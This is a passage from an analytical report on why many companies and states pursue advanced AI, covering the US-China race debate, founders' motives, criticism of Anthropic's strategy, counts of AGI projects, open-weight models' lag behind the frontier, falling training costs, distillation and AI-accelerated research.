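The case is weaker evidence about what would happen if a company rejected all military work. Anthropic objected to only two uses, and in April, during the dispute, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos. If all four companies had refused together, Hegseth would have had no comparable American vendor. But he could still have tried to use the Defense Production Act, so even a joint refusal might not last without the government's consent.

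### Is there really a race?

Some researchers think that people who gain from talk of an AI race have exaggerated the race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that such talk could be dangerous whether or not the race was real, because it encourages developers to cut corners on safety and makes conflict more likely. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh went further, concluding that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.).

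Technology companies have an interest in promoting the story of an AI race between America and China, since it helps them argue for government support and against regulation. Trump has also used it, claiming that stronger regulation could let China overtake America, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). These interests are a reason to check the story, though it could still be true.

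China's public behavior gives the critics some support. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public signs that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, nor do they see the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. ABC News describes American companies using advanced chips to pursue the most capable models, while China pursues wide adoption of cheaper open models. The US government hasn't always behaved as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed some sales of powerful Nvidia chips to China.

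The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks the main contest is over who uses AI best. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gain power more by spreading a general-purpose technology through their economies than by inventing it or dominating its newest industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine-based manufacturing across many industries. If AI follows this pattern, a lead of a few months at the frontier matters little, and a country could slow its frontier development without losing much.

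Ding's historical account may be a poor guide if AI can rapidly improve itself, because no earlier technology could. Even if he is right, a contest to spread AI could produce many competing developers, perhaps more than a race to superintelligence would. His argument weakens the case for hurrying, but it doesn't change the forecast that many actors will build advanced AI.

Others insist that the contest is real. Graham Allison, a scholar of war between great powers, has called AI central to "the fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen", meaning one between a rising power and an established one. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du write in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that Washington fears slowing down would let China catch up, while Beijing fears slowing down would leave it further behind. If both governments have these fears, the fears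 are enough to start Jervis's spiral, whoever first talked about a race. China's 2017 plan also shows that Americans did not invent China's ambition to lead, though the plan was about AI in general, not superintelligence.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race for safety's sake. With a comfortable lead, it could pause for safety work and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan depends on China not attacking first and then accepting American terms, and on Washington using its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so, and they warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator at home.

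Their paper's main argument is that racing brings three dangers: the United States could lose, the race could provoke a war that turns nuclear, or humanity could lose control of superintelligence whichever country built it. They think China may not be racing yet but could feel compelled to if the United States does. The weak point is that outsiders know little about China's intentions. They say only that China doesn't appear to be racing "at any rate in public", and China could behave the same way in public while running a secret program.

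Their proposal that rival states share what they learn about making AI safe makes sense either way. Each state has a selfish reason to share, because no state gains if a rival loses control of superintelligence. The United States similarly told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing could make the competing projects safer, but it would not reduce their number. It is also hard, because some safety research makes models more useful, and a government that fears its rival will hesitate to give that research away.

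## Scientific curiosity and the hope of a better world

Some people would want to build advanced AI even if it offered no profit or military advantage. Scientists may want to know how intelligence works and whether a machine can have it. Others want to build it because they expect it to end disease and poverty, or to be humanity's rightful successor.

Curiosity gives people more reason to compete than hope does. A curious scientist wants to make the discovery personally and loses something if a rival makes it first. Someone who only wants a cure for cancer should be glad if anyone finds it. Hope alone is therefore a poor reason to start another AI company, but people who also distrust the existing companies have often started their own.

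### The wish to find out

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. At a 1954 hearing on his security clearance, he said that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they succeed. His own record was an example. In 1949 he chaired a committee that advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, which nobody yet knew how to make work. Two years later, colleagues found an elegant design. Although the weapon was just as terrible, Oppenheimer testified that he could hardly imagine the committee writing the same report if it had known of that design.

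Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, gave a similar answer in *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom. Hinton expected governments to use AI to terrorize people. When Bostrom asked why he was still doing the research, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

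Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. By then thousands of people were using methods he had helped to invent, so the field did not lose his knowledge when he left.

Curiosity also spreads knowledge, because scientists want credit from their peers and have to publish to get it. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, and OpenAI used it to build the GPT models that now compete with Google's. Frontier developers have since become much more secretive, so this effect is probably weaker now.

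Most curious scientists can't pay for a data center, however, so they have to join an organization that already has the money. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2023 that curiosity was behind its research, but he also had a successful hedge fund to pay for it. Curiosity makes it easier for companies and governments to hire scientists, but it only occasionally leads to a new frontier developer.

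### AI as a tool of science

Scientists also want AI for what it can discover. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, remained unproven for more than 160 years until a proof was found with AI in November 2026. A result like that gives anyone with a hard, unsolved problem a reason to want the next model.

But most scientists would be content to use models without building them. Some don't even need advanced AI. DeepMind's AlphaFold does little besides predict the shapes of proteins, yet it earned two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. How much scientists would lose without general AI depends on how many of their problems, like protein folding, have a clear goal and plenty of training data.

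Medicine offers the most popular benefits of AI, but they arrive slowly. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. In September 2026, the company gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before applying for approval. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei writes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation (Amodei). He wants regulators to accept simulations in place of some experiments. He also expects AI to find drugs with larger effects, which smaller trials could test. Without such changes, he thinks AI would produce more candidates than the system could handle. If he is right, faster approval might help patients more in the next few years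 than a faster race to build better models.

### The promise of a far better world

Hopes for AI go well beyond new drugs. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec imagined intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, which would inherit the future. In the 1990s, people with similar hopes met in an online group run by the Extropy Institute in California. They wanted to eliminate, in Khatchadourian's words, "disease, suffering, even death", and favored building superintelligence to do it. Bostrom became an active member in 1996. Kurzweil brought such ideas to a much larger audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which predicted that people would merge with machines and live as long as they chose.

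Leaders of AI companies have expressed similar ideas. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested in *The Merge* (2017) that unless humans merged with AI, they might be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one. In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), he predicted that triumphs such as "the discovery of all of physics" would become commonplace.

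Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) suggests that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He says he feels the urgency personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

People who believe this have an obvious reason to hurry, but a small reduction in the risk of extinction could justify a delay. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 60 million more deaths. But about 8 billion people are alive, so if the extra year of safety work cut the chance of AI killing everyone by 0.75 percentage points, it would save as many lives on average as the delay lost. The case for delay is stronger for anyone who also counts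 future generations. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, from a utilitarian point of view, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

Great hopes therefore justify rushing only if the extra time would do little to improve safety. Amodei writes that even one or two more years could greatly reduce the risk, and he now wants the whole industry to slow down.

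The calculation depends on people wanting humanity to survive. Someone who sees machines as humanity's rightful heirs may not count replacement as a loss. Sotala and Yampolskiy found only two writers with that view, but at least one powerful person has defended it. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalls that Google's cofounder Larry Page defended digital life at a party as the natural next step in evolution and accused Elon Musk of being "speciesist" for putting humans first. Their disagreement helps explain why Musk wanted a rival to Google.

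### How distrust creates new developers

At least four of the five best-known AI startups began partly because their founders didn't trust somebody else to build advanced AI.

DeepMind fits this pattern least, because it had few rivals to distrust in 2010. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. They did worry about what others might do with their work. Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, and when Google bought the company in 2014, the founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale.

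Altman made this distrust explicit in a May 2015 email to Musk, writing that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit that December.

Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says their theory was that a careful company could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company didn't exist.

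Musk had fallen out with OpenAI too. In March 2023 he incorporated an AI company, xAI, and signed an open letter asking every laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. He said OpenAI was teaching its models to be politically correct. He wanted a model that sought the truth, and hoped that an AI curious about the universe would find humans too interesting to destroy.

In 2024, Ilya Sutskever left his post as OpenAI's chief scientist and cofounded Safe Superintelligence. The company promised to work on only one product, a safe superintelligence, and to protect that work from short-term commercial pressure.

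So distrust of Google helped create OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI helped create three more companies. Each founder may have been right to distrust the others, but the number of competitors grew each time.

This can happen even if most potential founders judge well. Suppose ten groups are each considering whether to start a laboratory, and another laboratory would make the world less safe. Each group has a 20% chance of mistakenly believing its own would help. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 89% (1 − 0.8^10), and it will tend to be the group most confident in its own trustworthiness. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Groups can avoid it by taking into account that others have considered the same situation and held back.

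OpenAI's 2018 charter committed the company to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. This could reduce the number of competitors, but OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified, and people who start a company because they distrust its rivals are less likely to decide that one does.

### "Better us than them"

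The reasoning behind these companies has four premises:

1. Others will build advanced AI whether or not we do.
2. We would build it more carefully than whoever would otherwise lead.
3. Competition will not make us much less careful.
4. Our joining will not make the others so much faster or more careless that it cancels the benefit.

If all four are true, the world is safer with the new company in it. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic calls its own version of this argument "a calculated bet" (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*).

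Companies can make the first premise true for each other. Suppose five companies would each stop if the other four did. Each can truthfully say that AI is coming regardless, yet together they could stop it. Amodei answers that authoritarian states would continue, so stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable". If Chinese developers would carry on alone, this is a reason to stay ahead of them, but it gives Anthropic much less reason to stay ahead of OpenAI.

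As for the second premise, only one company can be the most careful, and even that one might be too dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". He thinks Anthropic is a great company if its methods can solve the problems of AI safety, but that the outlook is grim for everyone if those problems are much harder.

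*The MisAnthropic Statement* attacked the third premise on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Organized by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, it accuses Anthropic of a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". It had more than 1,000 signatures by November 24, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

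*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the center's three charges against Anthropic. The center said that the company warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that it dropped its commitments to unilateral pauses, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Anthropic's prospectus supports the charge about self-improving AI, because the company's business plan depends on such AI. Yet in November Amodei proposed a law with speed limits to prevent full self-improvement. These positions are compatible if Anthropic will slow down only when its rivals do. In that case its leaders may be sincere, but that gives the public little extra protection until such a law passes.

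The record on lobbying is more mixed. Lansing says that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and endorsed a far weaker bill the following year. But after lawmakers amended SB 1047, Anthropic told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The signatories have little else in common. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants to stop the race to superintelligence, while Guillaume Verdon founded a movement to speed up AI. Their agreement is a warning about Anthropic's reputation, but we can learn little from it about what should replace the company's strategy. Some signatories have ties to Anthropic's competitors. Igor Babuschkin cofounded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, has advised xAI on safety.

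The fourth premise depends on how rivals respond. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% under the present leader and would be 6% under a more careful newcomer. If the newcomer has an even chance of taking the lead, its entry cuts the average risk to 8%. But if the extra competition adds three percentage points whoever leads, the average risk becomes 11%, which is higher than if the newcomer had stayed out.

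Amodei argues that competition can also make rivals safer, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". This is plausible, since AI companies compete hard for researchers. This approach probably works best for practices that are easy to copy, and less well for slowing down, because a rival that slowed down would lose customers. Amodei concedes that a leading company has the most influence over the others but also "accelerates the field".

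In an earlier newsletter, *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, the Center for AI Safety described the opposite process, in which looser safety commitments speed up AI development, which gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further. No one has measured which effect is stronger. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record "validates the overall strategy", but the record cannot show how fast OpenAI or Google would have moved if Anthropic had never existed.

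In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (posting as So8res, 2026) says he has no confident answer on whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because one would do it more safely than the competition. But he thinks anyone who takes on this responsibility has an even greater duty to "change the circumstances" that seem to require it. On this view, a company that relies on the first premise should work hard to make it false. Amodei's proposed law is an attempt to do that. Opposing other people's safety laws without offering something as strong would count against the company.

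### An ideology behind the race

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that an ideology drives the pursuit of general AI. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements:

- Transhumanism, which favors using technology to enhance human beings
- Extropianism and cosmism, which look forward to new kinds of minds spreading through space
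- Singularitarianism, which expects superhuman AI fairly soon
- Rationalism, here the community around the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which tries to improve people's reasoning
- Effective altruism, which uses evidence to look for the best ways of doing good
- Longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future

Gebru and Torres trace this bundle to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. According to a summary by DAIR, Gebru's research institute, they think eugenic attitudes such as racism and ableism remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They argue that the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and concentrate power, while companies talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to escape accountability. They would rather researchers built systems for defined tasks, which people can test properly. Their claim is about the ideologies behind the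 race. Globaia, a website that explains the paper, points out that many people who work on AI may be unaware of these ideologies.

Good evidence supports part of this. Bostrom and Kurzweil belonged to these movements long before AI was profitable, and three of effective altruism's biggest funders were early investors in Anthropic.

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan grants that people in Silicon Valley share assumptions that outsiders easily miss, such as that the future will soon get very strange. But Brennan denies that TESCREAL is a single creed. The label covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to pause AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks people will die if AI is delayed. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan thinks Torres and the longtermists mostly disagree about facts, such as whether AI could drive humanity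 extinct within 30 years.

This is a serious problem for the theory, because beliefs shared by the builders and their fiercest opponents can explain why both groups take AI so seriously, but not why only one of them builds it. Distrust, money and different estimates of the danger explain more of that difference. An idea's origins are also poor evidence of the motives of people who hold it today, so Gebru and Torres would need to show that the old attitudes still affect AI companies' decisions.

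The theory also explains how some of the leading companies started better than it explains why armies and investors elsewhere want AI.

### Motive or marketing

Stated ideals help a company recruit staff and attract investors, so its public statements are weak evidence of what its leaders want. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. Karpf argues that money shapes new technologies unless regulation changes the incentives, and that AI companies shouldn't regulate themselves.

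Private documents are better evidence than public statements. Altman's 2015 email to Musk was private until a lawsuit made it public. But it was still a pitch, because Altman wanted the support of Musk, who already feared Google.

Contracts can also reveal a company's priorities. The AI Now Institute cites a report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits, while OpenAI promises in its charter that AGI will benefit all of humanity. The contrast is striking, but a contract needs a test that accountants can apply, and they can't measure whether AGI benefits all of humanity.

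Even warnings about AI can have a commercial purpose. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. This disclosure protects the company from lawsuits by shareholders who might otherwise say it hid the danger.

Leaving a very well-paid job at an AI company may show more about a person's ideals than taking one, because leaving requires a sacrifice. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned in September 2026 and said that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. If the most worried employees keep leaving, those who remain will be more comfortable with the race, and a company's ideals may weaken without anyone deciding to abandon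 them.

Surveys of AI researchers have mostly covered what they expect, not why they do the work. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and found that 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. But between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Many researchers evidently continue their work despite seeing a serious danger, but the survey doesn't show whether they are motivated by hope, curiosity or the need for an income.

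OpenAI's early history suggests that ideals can be enough to start an AI laboratory, but that keeping it at the frontier takes investors. Its founders announced $1 billion in pledges for a nonprofit that would not need to make money. It received only about $130 million in donations, far too little for the computers it wanted, so in 2019 it created a profit-making arm and took a $1 billion investment from Microsoft.

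## How many actors can build advanced AI

OpenAI's founders wanted to build advanced AI but still needed Microsoft's money. Most people who want the technology could never raise that much. Whether many actors will compete to develop advanced AI therefore depends on how many of those who want it can build it.

### The first counts

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, made the first systematic attempt to list everyone trying to build AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 active projects in 30 countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 projects in 37 countries.

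The increase came almost entirely from better searching. For the second survey, the researchers added Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. With the new methods, they found that at least 70 projects in 36 countries had already been active in 2017. By 2020, 13 of those had stopped and 15 new ones had started.

The researchers used only public information, mostly in English. They counted any project that was working toward AGI and had shown some sign of activity in the past three years. They call their count of 72 projects a lower bound because they could not see secret projects. But the list also includes hobbyists, and it counts a project with five or fewer full-time people the same as DeepMind. The largest projects had over 100 times the staff of the smallest. The surveys are therefore much better evidence of how many projects were trying to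 build AGI than of how many could succeed.

Most of the projects fell into three clusters. The first was companies that worked on safety and said they wanted to benefit humanity. The second was academic groups that wanted to advance knowledge and did little about safety. The third was mainly small companies with various goals and no visible safety work. Only three projects named profit as a goal, although 45 were at for-profit companies. Nine had military connections, mostly through grants for basic research, and the researchers found no sign of a government pursuing AGI for strategic advantage.

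These counts are now out of date. The researchers left out projects that did only deep learning, the training of large neural networks, unless those projects said they were aiming at AGI. They did this because there were too many such projects to survey and experts disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to general intelligence. All of today's leading models use deep learning. The four largest projects in 2020 were DeepMind, OpenAI and two attempts to simulate the brain, both of which have since ended. Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek did not exist yet.

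### Who is building it now

The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability, and every model to top it since 2023 has been American.

A larger group is some months behind. Most of its best-known members are Chinese companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, as well as the American company Meta. Amazon released an open-weight model, Ergo, on December 1, 2026. xAI trains large models too, and the French company Mistral has released open weights since 2023.

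Several researchers have measured how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds the day a closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses only tests of hacking and computer security. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares tests with public questions to tests with secret ones.

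| Developer or model | Measure | Time behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model | Overall score, December 3, 2026 | 93 days (Raschka) |
| Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model | Overall score, December 3, 2026 | 177 days (Raschka) |
| Best open-weight models | Average since January 2026 | 4 months (Epoch AI) |
| Best Chinese models | Average since 2023 | 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 (Epoch AI) |
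| Zhipu's GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months (Barry) |
| Open-weight models | Public tests | 4–6 months (*How far behind are open models*) |
| Open-weight models | Private tests | 8–10 months (*How far behind are open models*) |

The longer estimates are probably closer to the truth. Developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles a public test, so secret questions are a fairer measure. These comparisons also include only released models. Anthropic's latest charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and the November one scores well above its best public model, according to the Chinese technology site 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Moonshot may also have better unreleased models, but it has less reason to hold them back because it gives its weights away.

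A model six months behind can still do a great deal. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October experiment in which researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly.

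Far more people adapt someone else's model than train their own. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. OpenRouter's figures exclude people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and another US House committee (2026) found that businesses across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, often in ways that are hard to track.

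Someone who adapts a model can teach it new skills or remove its safeguards, but cannot easily make it much more intelligent, so these users should not count as actors able to build advanced AI. They could still obtain it if a developer released the weights of an advanced model. Anyone with enough computers could then run the model, and nobody could take it back.

### What keeps the field small

Chips are the narrowest bottleneck. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for AI, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML knows how to make. A developer also needs electricity. A one-gigawatt data center uses about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, and connecting it to the grid can take years.

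The United States uses its position in this supply chain to hold China back by banning sales of its most advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the best chip they can buy under license is Nvidia's second-tier H200 (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, and that China was "probably many years behind".

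Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in other countries. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* that the Commerce Department issued a rule on November 16 to stop this. Data centers abroad that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran and some other countries must now identify the end users. Sellers also need additional licenses to supply Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that chips will be passed on. Johnson (2026) describes the rule in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* as an interim final rule, so the department may still revise it.

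Chinese developers are only months behind American developers despite U.S. export controls. The controls may have kept them from catching up completely, but nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The controls also give China a strong reason to develop chips that the United States cannot control. If China succeeds, the controls will have delayed a competitor for some years and then lost most of their effect.

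Most other actors can't afford to build advanced AI, though the cost of a single training run isn't what stops them. Developers measure training in operations, the individual multiplications and additions that chips perform. California's main AI safety law, SB 53, starts to apply at 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 30,000 of them would need a little over three months for a run of that size. If each chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the run costs about $140 million, which is less than Anthropic's revenue in a day.

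Many of the best models need even less compute. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. His colleague Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the figure, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). However, a commenter on backslashN's Shortform (2026) points out that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more.

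The final training run is only the last step, however. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that training its V3 model had cost $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. A developer at the frontier also runs thousands of experiments, pays enough to keep researchers from leaving for rivals, and needs far more chips to serve its customers. Most of the hundreds of billions of dollars goes to these expenses. A follower can skip many of the experiments if it can learn what the leader found.

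### What lets others catch up

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compares models on a common scale of ability and estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 ÷ 6^3, or about 4.6 × 10^23, in three years. A training run that costs $140 million today would then cost about $650,000, even on the same chips.

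The result depends heavily on the rate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an earlier estimate of threefold a year, which would bring the cost down only to about $5 million. The same paper estimates that a dollar of hardware can do about 1.3 times as much each year. With that hardware improvement included, the run would cost about $300,000 at the faster rate and $2.4 million at the slower one. Thousands of organizations could pay either amount.

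The cost of reaching any fixed level of AI ability, including advanced AI, keeps falling. The first developer to build advanced AI may need billions of dollars, while one that follows three years later may need a tiny fraction of that. One concern is that computers too small for any inspector to notice might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Followers will not necessarily overtake the leaders, who also benefit from the improvements that lower the cost and often make them first. A company can also keep a new method secret for a while.

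Methods spread in several ways. Researchers still publish some papers. Employees change jobs or start companies, and California, where most American developers are, does not let employers enforce noncompete agreements. Open-weight models let engineers anywhere study and build on a working design.

Developers can also learn from a rival's model without seeing its weights. In distillation, they ask a stronger model many questions and train their own model on the answers. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale". The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. Reuters reported in November that an American official considered distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while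 two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

If Chinese developers depend mainly on distillation, they are partly copying American frontier models and would slow down if those models stopped improving, whereas developers relying mainly on their own research would continue to progress. They have probably done some of both. American officials have an interest in blaming theft, but any company that could cheaply obtain a better model's answers would have a strong incentive to use them. Distillation alone also cannot explain the efficient designs of its own that DeepSeek has published.

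### Simultaneous discovery

Rivals often make the same discovery without copying each other. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, for example, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both thought of natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas argued that an invention requires able people and the earlier inventions it combines, and that once there were boats and steam engines, somebody was going to build a steamboat.

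Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), arguing that independent discovery by several people is the normal case. He thought many discoveries seem to have had only one discoverer because others dropped the same work when they saw it in print. This explanation is plausible, and scientists' fear of being beaten to publication supports it, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because any discovery with one known discoverer can be counted as one that somebody else was about to make.

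A new case came in October 2026, when AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Computer scientists had relied on this hypothesis for about 25 years. It said that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the size of the problem. OpenAI released a refutation by its AI on October 26. Anthropic posted its own, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16. OpenAI's result was not public then, so Claude could not have copied it. Both companies evidently had unreleased models capable of the same major result within days of each other.

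The spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, is a closer comparison than mathematics, because building AI requires expensive data centers as well as ideas. OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. DeepSeek's R1 followed only 130 days later, by Raschka's count. DeepSeek had an advantage over OpenAI because it already knew that such a model could be built.

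### Could one developer pull away?

Three developments could still leave one developer, or very few: rising costs, a leader whose AI improves itself, and a government takeover.

Rising costs have already excluded universities, most startups and most countries from frontier AI development. If each generation of models requires several times the investment of the last, more companies will have to give up. Cheap open-weight models could speed this up by taking away the profits that pay for the next generation, and Cloutier and colleagues report that investors worry about this. But Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta can pay for AI with money from their other businesses, and China's government can support its own developers for as long as it chooses. Costs alone would probably leave a handful of developers across at least two countries.

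Self-improvement is a more serious objection. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers now produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. It also says that AI cannot yet develop its own successor without people, and that reaching that point is "not inevitable". The evaluation group METR has investigated how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on that investigation, interprets the findings to mean that Anthropic is already progressing at least twice as fast as it ever did before AI contributed much.

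Suppose a leader is three months ahead of its rival and doubles its speed, while the rival continues at the old pace. After a year, the leader has made two years' worth of ordinary progress, and its lead has grown from three months to fifteen. If that continued, the rival would soon be irrelevant.

If the leading developer uses its models to speed up its research, a rival will probably do the same once its own models are good enough. If the rival reaches that level three months later and gets the same benefit, it will stay three months behind. The difference in ability at any given moment will be larger, because more progress happens in three months, but the rival will still reach each level the leader has reached. The leader's advantage will last only if it gains something the others cannot reproduce soon afterward, or if three months is long enough for it to stop them.

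Computing power also limits how far a leader can get ahead by using AI to do research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress as proportional to (research labor)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45. If AI quadruples the labor and the computing power stays the same, progress speeds up only about 2.1 times, because the extra researchers have to wait for chips to test their ideas. METR attributes 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli thinks the share is below half after accounting for the extra computing power Anthropic bought. If this is right, a leader would struggle to pull away from a rival with as many chips. However, the exponents are only rough guesses, and much better AI might need fewer experiments.

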